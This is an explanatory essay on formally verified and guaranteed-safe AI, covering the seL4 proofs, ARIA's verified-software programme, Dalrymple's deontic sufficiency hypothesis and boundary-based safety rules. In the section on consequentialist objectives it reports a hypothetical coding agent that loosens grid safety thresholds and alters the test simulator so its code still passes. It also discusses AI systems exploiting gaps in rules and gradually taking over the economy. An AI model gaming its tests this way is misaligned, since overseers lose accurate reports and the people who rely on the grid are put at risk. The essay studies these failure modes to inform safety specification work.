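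One of its components was seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that decides which memory each program may use and when it may run. The security specification for seL4 has three main properties. As an example, a computer at an electrical substation might run two programs on seL4. One opens and closes the circuit breakers, and the other displays the substation's status on a web page.

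| Property | What the proof rules out | Example at the substation |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The kernel does something its specification doesn't allow | The kernel crashes while handling a request from the breaker program |
| Integrity | A program changes data without permission | The web program alters a command to a breaker |
| Confidentiality | A program learns information without permission | The web program obtains the operators' password |

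Functional correctness compares two descriptions of the kernel. One is the code that actually runs, and the other is an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do. The proof establishes that the code can do only what the specification permits:

$$\text{behaviours}(\text{code}) \subseteq \text{behaviours}(\text{specification}).$$

Integrity then requires less additional work. If the specification never lets the web program change a breaker command, and the code does only what the specification permits, the web program can't change the command in the running kernel either.

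Confidentiality is harder because it is a hyperproperty, a condition on several trajectories at once. If two runs differ only in the operators' password, everything the web program can observe must be the same in both, since any difference would reveal something about the password. Functional correctness doesn't guarantee this. For example, if the specification requires only that a certain request return "some number", a kernel that always returned the password, written as a number, would be functionally correct. The specifiers have to remove such freedom wherever a secret could affect the choice.

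On 21 August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that develops the seL4 proofs, announced a proof of confidentiality for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture used in most phones. It had announced proofs of functional correctness and integrity for the same architecture in April 2024 and April 2025, respectively. Together, the three proofs establish that the kernel keeps programs isolated, so an attacker who takes over the web program can't use it to reach the breakers.

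The result depends on a published list of assumptions. For example, the hardware has to work as documented, and the proof doesn't cover leaks through the processor's timing, such as how quickly shared memory responds. Customers and attackers can both use the list to look for weaknesses, but this is still much better than the usual situation, in which nobody knows what a system's security depends on.

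The confidentiality proof also restricted how people could use the kernel. If one program could finish early and hand its remaining time to the next, the second could learn something about the first from its own start time. The proof therefore required a timetable, compiled into the kernel, that gave each group of programs a set amount of time and never changed while the system ran. Developers found this hard to work with, and relaxing it safely took further proof work. In June 2026, Proofcraft delivered and verified a version that can switch between several predetermined timetables, for instance to give programs longer turns while the system is starting up.

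Each proof also applies to a particular version of the kernel. In June 2026 Proofcraft proved the functional correctness of a configuration for real-time uses such as cars, but only on the RISC-V processor architecture. It still has to adapt the proof for Arm.

seL4's specifiers had a big advantage over anyone trying to define harm. Memory, messages and permissions exist inside the machine, where they have exact meanings. The specification also avoids any judgement about which accesses are good ones. The designer of each system decides what the web program may read, and the kernel enforces that decision, wise or not. If the designer lets the web program send breaker commands, it can cause a blackout without violating anything that Proofcraft has proved. Similarly, the red teams' failure to break the HACMS software is good evidence that the specifications covered what skilled attackers would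 try, but the same proofs would have held aboard a helicopter whose pilot flew into a hill.

### What the security teams must specify

In its May 2026 call for proposals, ARIA argues that computer security favours attackers only because of how people build software. It limits the argument to "pure cyber", attacks that consist of sending data to a machine. These attacks make code do something its designers didn't intend. If engineers can specify everything the code should do and prove that it does nothing else, attackers have no unintended behaviour to exploit. The argument is sound for the attacks it covers if the specification has no gaps and the assumptions hold. It doesn't cover deception of employees, misconfigured systems, tampering with suppliers or physical leaks.

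The main obstacle has been the amount of work verification takes. Verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly one person-year per 340 lines. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and larger systems have usually needed more effort per line. ARIA expects AI to reduce this work. It cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, on which off-the-shelf language models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third. Frontier models have improved considerably since then. However, the models are given the specification and have to produce the rest, so the benchmark measures the part of the work in which a checker can catch mistakes.

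A recent success that Ammann describes in her letter shows how much can depend on the remaining part. A team working on Lean, a language for writing proofs, used general-purpose AI to translate the compression library zlib into Lean. It then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x \quad \text{for every file } x.$$

This is an excellent specification because it is short, anyone can understand it, and it rules out any loss of data. But a program that leaves every file unchanged satisfies it without compressing anything. The equation also does not limit how much memory a malicious file can use when someone opens it. A user who cares about compression or memory use has to add requirements for them.

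ARIA's call contains several sample targets with sketched specifications. One concerns networks that use WireGuard, a program that creates encrypted connections between devices. A "control plane" tells each device which others it may contact. Let $A_t$ be the set of pairs of devices that the access policy allows to communicate at time $t$, and let $C_t$ be the set of pairs that the control plane has configured to do so. The central security rule is then

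$$C_t \subseteq A_t \quad \text{at every time } t.$$

Engineers can prove this the same way as the earlier claim about grid frequency. They show that it holds when the network starts and that no permitted event can break it. These events include enrolling a device, changing its keys and withdrawing its access.

The formula is simple, but the specifiers still have choices to make. A control plane that connects nobody satisfies it, just as a do-nothing controller satisfies the harm formula, so ARIA asks for *exactly* the configuration the policy calls for. A subtler choice is what $C_t$ should mean when access is withdrawn. Suppose an employee's laptop is stolen and the operator withdraws its access at noon, but the other devices receive the update a few seconds later. If $C_t$ means the settings installed on those devices, the rule is false during those seconds. If it means the settings the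 control plane has calculated, the rule can be true while the thief is still connected. A useful specification would add a deadline for the update and an assumption about how long messages take to arrive.

In ARIA's sketch, the proof would also assume that the encrypted connections work and that whoever issues identities does so correctly. An attacker who tricks the issuer into approving a device would get in without violating the specification.

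ARIA acknowledges that specifications may be incomplete and that threat models may omit real attacks. It therefore pairs the "Blue Teams" that build and verify software with an independent red team. In each eight-week cycle, the Blue Teams build for six weeks while the red team watches, the red team attacks for one week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. Teams can keep ownership of their software, but they must publish all their specifications and proofs.

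Red-teaming makes more sense in this programme than it did for chatbots, even though Dalrymple founded the programme partly because red-teaming gives weak assurance. If the proofs are valid, the attackers needn't search for violations of the specification, and can spend their week testing the assumptions and looking for harmful behaviour that the specification permits.

### Where the programme stands

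ARIA planned to spend £20 million on three to six blue teams and one red team. It instead backed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android phones. Work was due to start in September 2026, so it is too early to judge the results. The projects end in November 2027, which leaves time for about eight cycles.

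More teams may still join. ARIA accepts proposals at any time and reviews them every quarter, although it may make no awards in a given round. The latest deadline was 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect, and each new team can expect between £2.5 million and £3.5 million. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann has not decided whether to open another call that year for applications beyond security.

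Her thesis still describes the original kind of specification, which limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, and still lists power grids, medical devices and clinical trials among the eventual uses. But the successful specifications cover components such as a kernel or a compression library, the ones ARIA has sketched cover bounded pieces of software, and none of them refers to harm to people.

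Verifying a component can help set a limit on harm. For example, the world model for a power grid has to include some probability that a false command reaches a circuit breaker. If engineers prove that the control software accepts commands only from authorised devices, they can replace the estimate for one cause of false commands with narrower assumptions about hardware and identities. Someone still has to estimate the other causes and how a false command would affect the people who depend on the power.

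The other causes may well account for most of the risk. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of all cyberattacks, with the rest involving methods such as deceiving employees. Suppose a grid has a yearly risk of one in 1,000 that a cyberattack harms somebody, and the same proportions apply. Perfectly verified software would reduce the risk to six or seven in 10,000. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the risk would still be at least six times a limit of one in 10,000, and proving more about the software would not reduce it further.

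## The hypothesis that a few prohibitions are enough for survival

The specifications ARIA has sketched protect pieces of software. Dalrymple's original plan needed a much broader one, for an AI system powerful enough to change the world. He thought it could still be fairly short, because it would only have to keep humanity safe. He called this conjecture the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, where "deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions.

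### Three claims in one

Dalrymple stated the hypothesis in the December 2022 post that introduced his Open Agency Architecture. It concerns features of finite trajectories in the world model. Each feature takes a value of zero or less, and zero means that nothing has gone wrong in that respect. The hypothesis is that some set of features meets three conditions:

- Humans can understand the features.
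- If all the features are near zero, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable.
- Bringing all the features to zero is feasible, with high probability, using scientifically accessible technology.

One feature might be the negative of the number of people killed by violence in a year. Its value would be 0 if no one were killed and −3 if three people were.

It is much easier to write a specification that meets two of the conditions than one that is understandable, sufficient for survival and feasible. "Nobody ever dies" is easy to understand and would certainly keep humanity alive, but no technology can achieve it. "The Moon stays in orbit" is understandable and feasible, but it wouldn't keep humanity alive. A huge neural network trained on human judgements of disaster might be sufficient and feasible, but nobody could understand it.

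The word "prohibitions" is slightly misleading. A murder lowers the feature no matter who commits it, so a system that did nothing would fail, because it would have to stop people from killing each other. In a footnote, Dalrymple relaxes this requirement for an initial period in which the system builds "planetary-scale infrastructure". The score would then include only the difference made by the system's own actions.

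### Why the aim is only survival

The reasoning behind the hypothesis comes from *AI Neorealism*, another of Dalrymple's posts that month. Chris Lakin, who has written many of the explanations of this part of the plan, quotes it in *Safety First* (2024). Dalrymple asks how best to build an AI system that helps people "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than the existing ones. The acute risk period is roughly the time when somebody could build an AI system that destroys humanity and nobody could reliably stop them. He thinks ending this period probably doesn't require aligning AI with everything good and beautiful.

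He therefore looks for a property $Q$ that lies between two extremes:

$$\text{all principles humanity would endorse on reflection} \;\Rightarrow\; Q \;\Rightarrow\; \text{don't kill everyone}.$$

A system that followed every principle humanity would endorse after long reflection would satisfy $Q$, and a system that satisfied $Q$ would not kill everyone. Dalrymple calls the distance between these two standards a "vast moral gulf" and finds it plausible that some natural property lies inside it. We might expect such a wide gulf to contain many candidates for $Q$, but they may all be hard to write down.

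$Q$ also has to prevent more than extinction. In 2022 Dalrymple counted a permanent loss of human influence over the future as a catastrophe, even if it happened peacefully.

The hypothesis is easier to believe over short periods. According to *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Dalrymple was optimistic about finding rules that would ensure safety for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution. He compared this to protecting people's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, which requires no understanding of music. It's a good analogy, and it also shows how such a rule can fail, since some antibiotics damage hearing even in complete silence.

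The 2022 post suggests that the founders might let the top-level system run for "some number of decades". If a list of rules had a 0.1% chance each week of missing something fatal, the chance of disaster would be about 0.4% over four weeks and about 41% over ten years. People could revise the list during that time, which would help with any gap they noticed before it caused a disaster.

### Boundaries and Markov blankets

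Dalrymple's main candidate for $Q$ is that the AI system should prevent violations of people's boundaries, starting with any it might cause itself. The idea comes largely from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space (Critch, 2023). His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a digital firewall and a national border.

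The mathematical version uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once the state of the blanket is known, information about the outside reveals nothing more about the inside. Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, explains this for a person. Light reaches the eyes, which are part of the boundary, and the eyes then send signals to the brain. With the boundary divided into a part that receives and a part that acts, the diagram is a loop:

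*surroundings → skin and senses → thoughts and organs → speech and movement → surroundings*

Most importantly, no arrow directly connects the surroundings with the thoughts and organs. Direct influence inward is called infiltration, and direct influence outward, such as mind-reading, is called exfiltration. Lakin defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. He acknowledges that real blankets leak, since viruses get in and brain waves get out.

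Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, measures the leak. Let $V$ be the state of the inside, $P$ the part of the boundary that receives, $A$ the part that acts, and $E$ the environment. Infiltration is then

$$\operatorname{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \;\big|\; V_t,A_t,P_t\big).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one variable carries about another, and $\operatorname{Agg}$ combines the values from all the time steps, for instance by averaging them. The result is zero if the environment adds no information about the person's next state beyond what is in the person's present state and senses.

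Critch argues that boundaries make a better basis for agreement than most preferences, because different parties can verify them. For example, two people who disagree about what makes a good life can still agree on whether a knife pierced someone's skin.

However, bits are a poor measure of harm. Suppose that a gas the senses don't detect may enter a room and kill the person inside. If the probability of gas is one half, knowing whether it is there reveals one bit about the person's next state. If the probability is one in a million, the figure is about 0.00002 bits. If the gas is certain to come, the figure is zero because there is nothing left to learn, so a plan that was certain to gas everyone would register no infiltration.

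Dalrymple described a test that avoids this problem in a comment on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024). The test compares two models of a person. In the first, the ordinary model, the surroundings act on the person only through the boundary in the usual way. The second allows any influence to cross. An action "pierces" the boundary if it makes the ordinary model's predictions worse, relative to the second model's, than they would have been without the action. The ordinary model predicts that the person in the room will go on living, so the gas counts as a violation even when it is certain.

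The researcher Abram Demski objected that a Markov blanket around fixed regions of space can't follow a grasshopper when it jumps. He later stopped endorsing the general objection. Dalrymple's boundaries also divide up a causal model instead of physical space. But someone would still have to find the Markov blankets of eight billion people in a model of the real world. Lakin suggests inferring them from data about what influences what, but the only support he reports is that a researcher in that field thought it might be possible.

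### The rule in hard cases

Dalrymple's comment was a reply to a reader who had sent a list of awkward examples. His answers show how narrow the rule is.

| Action | Does it pierce the boundary? | Dalrymple's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by talking | Probably not | Speech uses the senses in the normal way |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | The rule needs separate goals for food and water |
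| Keeping a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | An omission has no counterfactual impact |
| Encasing an occupied house in concrete | Probably | People can normally walk out into the street |
| Exploiting an advert that someone else showed | Definitely not | The action uses an existing tendency without corrupting it |
| Showing the advert | Maybe | It depends on how far the advert resembles ordinary persuasion |

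Violence is the clearest case the rule is meant to cover. A bullet changes a person's insides in a way that no ordinary use of the senses could. The rule is also meant to cover pandemics, but another reader pointed out that a virus enters a cell much as food does. Dalrymple's test can probably distinguish the virus from food, because an infected cell stops behaving as a model of a healthy cell predicts. This works only if the modellers have already decided what counts as healthy.

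Cancer develops inside the blanket, so Dalrymple expects that the system could not be used to stop people from dying of it. This would be a serious omission in a theory of what matters, but the hypothesis is only about survival, and cancer doesn't threaten to end humanity. Pollution that causes cancer is harder to classify. A reader of Lakin and Dalrymple's *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) asked how much of a toxin someone can give another person before it becomes a violation, since everyone breathes out carbon dioxide. Any tolerance above zero can add up, because a billion AI systems that are each allowed to release a billionth of a lethal dose could together release a whole one.

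A surgeon's knife crosses the skin, just as an attacker's does. Dalrymple says that without some further rule, patients couldn't stop an overzealous protector from blocking the operation. He hopes for "boundary protocols", procedures by which people open their boundaries to each other. Critch's work contains the beginning of one. When two single-celled organisms exchange DNA, he counts no violation if each opens its boundary in accordance with its own way of making decisions. This condition helps with a conscious adult who asks for an operation, but less with an unconscious patient or a small child. In early 2024 Dalrymple didn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

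Consent also depends on persuasion, which Dalrymple calls a weak point of the concept. A persuasive message arrives through the eyes and ears, which the Markov blanket leaves open. A reader of Lakin's post on Markov blankets remarked that knowing you can be hijacked only through the expected channel doesn't help much. Dalrymple suggests forbidding superhuman systems to communicate with people at all. Human-level AI supervisors would reject any proposed action that they could interpret as a message. This rule would also block a flood warning, and a superhuman system might hide a message that the supervisors would miss. He mentions a formal criterion for deception as an alternative, but it requires modelling people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which he admits isn't entirely accurate.

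Slow economic displacement need not violate anyone's boundaries. Suppose AI-run companies buy 5% of the remaining human-owned businesses, land and machines each year, always at a price the owners accept. After 50 years, people own about 8% of what they started with. Dalrymple listed this kind of displacement among the possible catastrophes in 2022, so by his standard at the time, boundaries alone were not enough. He also wanted $Q$ to guarantee everyone the resources for at least their previous standard of living. That would prevent poverty, but people could still end up living on an income they had no power to protect.

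He seems to have become less worried about this outcome. According to the show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he now considers the gradual disempowerment of biological humans inevitable and not necessarily bad. Anyone who agrees can drop this case from the list of counterexamples, but only by using a weaker idea of existential safety.

An AI system may have to violate a prohibition to prevent a larger violation. Suppose a man is about to release a pathogen that will kill 1,000 people, and the system can stop him only by killing him. If its score counts only its own violations, the system has to let him go ahead. If the score counts everyone's violations, the system kills him, but it could also kill an innocent bystander to prevent two murders. Dalrymple has also sketched a "night watchman" AI whose score depends on the worst-off citizen. If all killings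 count as equally bad, one death scores the same as 1,000, so the system has no reason to intervene.

Adding up boundary violations gives the usual answer that the hospital should not harvest Billy's organs. The five patients' illnesses are inside their own boundaries, so only Billy's death counts as a violation. But in the pathogen case, somebody's boundary is violated whatever the system does, so no scoring method can give a score of zero.

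### Can people understand the features?

Supporters hope that boundaries are a natural abstraction, a concept that different minds would reach independently because it fits the structure of the world. If so, Dalrymple thinks the formal version could be "shockingly compact". He also points to laws, which have reduced bad behaviour by drawing increasingly formal lines around it. The comparison partly supports the idea, but a machine-checked specification has to settle its cases in advance, whereas courts interpret laws when a new case comes up and legislatures amend them after they fail.

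A reader of Lakin's *Safety First* estimated that a zoo's manual for keeping orangutans alive probably runs to a few hundred pages at most, and that much of it would apply to humans. People could read a specification of that length. But an orangutan kept alive according to the manual still lives in a zoo, and a specification that allowed humans to be kept the same way would hardly provide existential safety.

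The more serious difficulty is that people disagree about where the boundaries are. Readers of the dialogue between Lakin and Dalrymple asked when a foetus gets a boundary of its own and whether euthanasia always violates one. One reader thought some boundaries, such as property and the limits of a municipality, would have to follow local law and custom. This would make those boundaries easier to apply, but people could no longer discover them by studying cause and effect. In Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), Dalrymple calls treating individuals as not overlapping an important approximation, but says that "all the value and meaning" comes from the overlap.

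### Would the features be enough?

Some critics argue that no finite list of duties can secure survival. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a finite rule such as "do only what is on this list" can forbid infinitely many things. The objection is better understood as the claim that useful systems need so much freedom to act that any short list will leave a fatal gap. For example, if AI systems took over the whole economy, waited until people had forgotten how to run it, and then stopped work, most people would starve even though no AI system had touched anyone.

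Dalrymple accepts that boundaries are not enough. He would add a few positive goals, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere, and he agreed with Lakin that this list could be "tractably small". A requirement to maintain the food supply would cover the example. Whether the list stays small depends on how many other things people rely on without noticing, which nobody has counted.

A capable opponent makes this worse. One of Lakin's readers imagines that Bob wants to hurt Steve, whose boundary is perfectly protected. Bob creates minds of a kind that Steve would care about and torments them, without telling Steve. Specifiers could add a rule against this. But if a clever AI system looks for ways to hurt Steve, it will find some that no human has thought of, so closing every gap that humans can find may achieve very little.

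This seems right about a system that is trying to do harm, but it is less clear for one that pursues another goal and has no interest in Steve, since that system would have to come across the gap in the course of its work. Dalrymple can't rely much on that distinction, though, because he assumes that training may produce the most dangerous system consistent with good performance. He wants automated attackers to search the list for gaps before anyone relies on it, which would find more of them than people could alone.

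Another reader argued that a narrow boundary would leave easy ways to destroy a person without crossing it, but that if the boundary included everything the person depends on, people would cross each other's boundaries all the time. Protection would then depend mainly on rules about consent. The hard cases mostly support this argument. Food, persuasion and economic power all lie outside the narrow boundary, and a boundary that included them would make ordinary trade and conversation violations.

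Others would supplement the list with judgement. A commenter on the *Bold Plan* proposed that language models, prompted to act as benevolent stewards of civilisation, choose among the plans that obey the rules. Dalrymple liked the idea but still wanted "deontic guardrails that seem good enough to avoid catastrophe". The list would then have to prevent less on its own, but the proof would cover only the guardrails.

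### Is it feasible to satisfy them?

The man with the pathogen is also a problem for feasibility, because a system that can stop attackers only by force can't bring every feature to zero. The best reply is to protect people well enough that nobody needs to hurt the attacker. In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple describes buildings that keep out contaminated air and factories that verifiably make only protective masks. With enough of these buildings and masks, a released pathogen might infect almost nobody. Proving that a factory makes only masks is also far easier than proving that a genetic sequence is harmless.

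It's harder to see how equipment of this kind would end the acute risk period, which requires some protection against other people's dangerous AI. Stopping a government that is determined to build dangerous AI may mean crossing its border or entering its data centres. That could violate the specification, since Critch's examples of boundaries include national borders and firewalls. The specifiers could protect only human bodies, not states or property, but this would allow the system to take over any country as long as it injured no one.

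Dalrymple still believes the containment he had in mind is technically possible. He no longer thinks it is politically feasible, because China's attempt to make its own advanced chips has removed the incentive for rival powers to slow down together.

### Nobody has written the list

No complete formal list of this kind appears to exist. Critch's equations define a boundary for an abstract system, but someone still has to specify $V$, $P$, $A$ and $E$ for an actual person. Dalrymple states his test for piercing in words. Neither has published a set of features with tolerances, or an argument that keeping within those tolerances would make survival highly probable. In the 2023 discussion of the *Bold Plan*, one sympathetic participant said he would remain a bit sceptical until he saw a mathematical model of human boundaries.

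Researchers held two workshops on the subject in 2024. The second was supposed to produce mathematical models, but the participants spent much of it on control theory and other related questions. Dalrymple's ARIA thesis of that year didn't provide such a model either, since it left "Harmed" undefined.

His position in 2026 is more limited. He thinks people could make a good safety case for narrow uses of AI where humans can reliably audit the description of what counts as a hazard. The AI system would stay in a container and solve only problems with a single correct answer, leaving it no room to add anything else. He estimates that such tasks generate 5–12% of GDP.

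For the rest, he now relies on the AI systems themselves. In the dialogue with Vals, he says AI development will probably lead by default to systems that can end the acute risk period in a broadly acceptable way, because models learn a lot about goodness from human writing. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. None of this is evidence against the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which nobody has yet stated precisely enough to test.

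## Whether a safety specification is narrower than a specification of values

The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is one version of the broader claim that writing down what an AI system must not do is a smaller task than writing down everything people want from it. Much of the case for guaranteed-safe AI depends on this claim, because hardly anyone expects a complete specification of values. In a passage quoted in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, Dalrymple also sets aside the more modest goal of building an AI system that optimises the world for whatever its operators specify. He thinks solving that could be useful but doesn't consider it the main problem.

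The claim that a safety specification is narrower than a specification of values can mean at least five things, and it is much more plausible in some of these senses than in others. A safety specification might have a simpler form, because it sets a minimum standard instead of ranking every outcome. It might need less content. People with different values might agree on it more easily. It might tolerate mistakes better, or it might cover one task and ignore the rest of the world.

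### A pass mark instead of a ranking

A value specification ranks outcomes, while a safety specification only separates acceptable ones from unacceptable ones. Separating 1,000 possible outcomes takes 1,000 yes-or-no answers, but ranking them takes about 8,500, because there are $1000!$ possible orders and $\log_2(1000!)\approx 8{,}530$. With a million outcomes, ranking takes about 18 times as many answers as separating them. Even for a safety specification, somebody still has to judge every outcome or find a rule that classifies them.

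A safety specification that only sorts options into acceptable and unacceptable gives no guidance when every option is unacceptable. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the philosopher William D'Alessandro gives the example of an AI system that must cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction. It's crucial that the system choose the thousand deaths, but a rule that prohibits both gives it no reason to.

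Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such choices in their example of an autonomous car. Its specification is a "rulebook" in which some rules take priority over others, so a car that has to break a rule can break the less important one. Whoever ranks the rules must still decide, for instance, how much danger to a cyclist is justified to protect a passenger from a given danger.

A safety specification has the simpler form only if the system always has an acceptable option. The harm formula in the Safeguarded AI thesis ensures this, because doing nothing always satisfies it. The specification "hit no one" does not ensure it, because a car can end up where every manoeuvre hits somebody.

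### How much has to be said

Intuitively, a safety specification should be short because a rule against killing people, for example, can be written without describing what makes their lives worth living. This reasoning is good but limited.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that even an objective that is merely safe may take too much information to specify. In its example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could patch either fault once they knew about it, but there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

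Their theorem concerns a designer with true preferences $r^*$ over outcomes, who gives a very capable agent an approximate objective $\hat r$ to maximise. They compare two baselines. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random goal may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. An agent's performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ somewhere between the two. To stay above the threshold, the objective must contain at least this much information about the designer's preferences:

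$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\epsilon)\big).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is slightly above the value of maximising a random goal, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. This factor grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The other factor accounts for the possibility that this outcome may be unattainable, so the designer has to supply alternatives. If a capable agent could bring about any given outcome with probability at most $p$, the designer needs roughly $1/p$ alternatives.

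For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. The bound is far smaller under other assumptions. With $V^\dagger=0.5$, $\epsilon=0.001$ and $p$ at one in a million, it is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the text of a novel. The true requirement could be much larger than this minimum, but the theorem alone doesn't show that it is prohibitive, because that depends on how rare safe outcomes are.

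The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad tells us nothing about the others. Human values have more structure, and a requirement like "nobody is electrocuted" rules out an enormous number of outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes come in groups of equal value, but the values of different groups are still independent.

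The other assumption is that the objective contains no information about the environment beyond what the designer's preferences reveal. The harm formula doesn't meet this assumption, because its do-nothing baseline takes a lot of information from the existing world. The specifiers don't have to list everything that keeps residents alive, as long as they can recognise when a resident has come to harm. In a similar result, Marklund and colleagues themselves find that even a poor objective can do some good if the agent has to stay close enough to harmless, uninformed behaviour.

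The theorem is therefore a serious reason not to give a powerful maximiser a fixed score for outcomes, even a score made up entirely of prohibitions. It is weaker evidence against a limit set relative to a baseline. A safety specification can clearly be short for a microkernel or a power line, but nobody has shown that it can be short for a system that may do anything.

### What happens to the things an objective omits

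*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why omissions from an objective are dangerous. It describes the state of the world by $L$ numerical attributes that people care about, and assumes that more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot receives an objective that mentions only $J$ of these attributes, with $J<L$, and keeps increasing that objective as far as it can.

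If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. That would improve its score, so the state would not be final.

This needn't be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable. A second theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition is likely to hold when each extra unit of a good thing matters less, or takes more resources to produce, than the one before. If both conditions hold, the theorem applies whatever algorithm the robot uses.

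Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these start at 1 each, with diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero.

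### Whether the result applies to constraints

A defender of guaranteed-safe AI can object that a safety specification is a constraint, and that the system optimises a separate objective. We can test this objection by requiring the recommender to meet minimum levels while it maximises revenue and engagement.

| Minimum levels | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
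|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Well-being 5 | 6.1 | 0 | 5 | 17.2 |
| Diversity and well-being 4 | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 19.7 |
| Diversity and well-being 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Diversity and well-being 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |

If the specification protects only well-being, diversity still falls to zero, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof applies unchanged to anything that neither the objective nor the specification includes. Well-being falls to exactly the minimum the specification requires, because the system can use anything above that as a resource.

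The constraint limits every loss it covers, and the limit needn't be very accurate. Setting both minimums at 4 when 5 would have been best does almost no harm, but leaving out diversity altogether does much more. So including everything that matters in a safety specification seems more important than getting each limit exactly right.

Setting the minimums at the starting levels prevents any loss but also any gain, because the system is already using all its resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a similar remedy, in which the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, so that every gain on its objective is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard to do when the attributes are numerous and unknown.

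They also consider letting people update the objective as the robot works. This can help even with an incomplete objective, if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. People could likewise revise the limits in a safety specification before much damage has occurred.

The model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) is very simple, and the paper's NeurIPS meta-review records a concern about how far the results apply to real settings. Real systems often stop well short of the best possible score, and having more of something good isn't always better. The argument about omitted attributes still seems right for any system that optimises hard and can give up things people forgot to mention to get more of what they asked for.

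### Whether people who disagree can accept the same text

People with very different values can have reasons to support the same prohibition. D'Alessandro argues that when an AI system might cause a catastrophe, safety should take priority over making the system moral, and most of his reasons don't depend on a particular ethical theory. Caution is usually reversible, unlike extinction. People who think there are no moral truths still have prudential reasons to protect humanity's future, and those who believe in moral truths should doubt that a given AI system has found them.

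Dalrymple and colleagues add that parties who distrust each other could all read the same specification and check a proof that a system meets it. They compare this to nuclear treaties, some of which countries ratified largely because they could verify each other's actions.

People who agree on a sentence can still disagree about how to formalise it. Almost everyone accepts "don't harm patients", partly because everyone can read it in their own way. A family, a doctor and a priest may all endorse it and still disagree about whether switching off life support is harm. A formal predicate must be true or false in each case, so formalising the sentence exposes the disagreement. D'Alessandro calls an AI system safe if it doesn't "unduly" harm people, and leaves engineers, regulators and ethicists to decide what counts as undue.

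Even the goal of human survival doesn't have unanimous support. D'Alessandro discusses the philosopher David Benatar's argument that having children is wrong and that it would be better if humanity died out. Few people agree with Benatar, and a specification could reasonably require human survival anyway. Agreement on the obvious cases is probably much easier to reach for a safety specification than for a full account of values. It is harder to reach on abortion, euthanasia, pollution and acceptable risk, which a general specification has to address.

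### Mistakes on the safe side

Specifiers can use conservative predicates to err on the side of forbidding too much. The weights in a value specification have no such safe direction, because either too much or too little weight on cheap electricity is a mistake. A broad prohibition also seldom blocks anything people would want. If an AI system plans to kill a million people, it is far more likely that the system has gone wrong than that its users would approve on reflection.

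This works well when refusing does little harm. If a DNA synthesiser wrongly rejects an order, a laboratory loses some time, but the approach works badly when people depend on the system to act. D'Alessandro points out that nearly every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so an AI system that isn't allowed to take any such chance can't act at all. Setting a risk threshold above zero avoids this, but he thinks any such threshold will be arbitrary and sometimes open to criticism as too high or too low.

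Suppose a grid controller has four possible plans for a freezing evening. The world model gives each plan a risk of harm relative to doing nothing. The modellers know that the model is wrong with a probability of at most $10^{-8}$ per command, so they add $10^{-8}$ to a plan's risk for each command in it. The risks are in millionths.

| Plan | Commands | Risk in the model | Allowance for model error | Provable limit |
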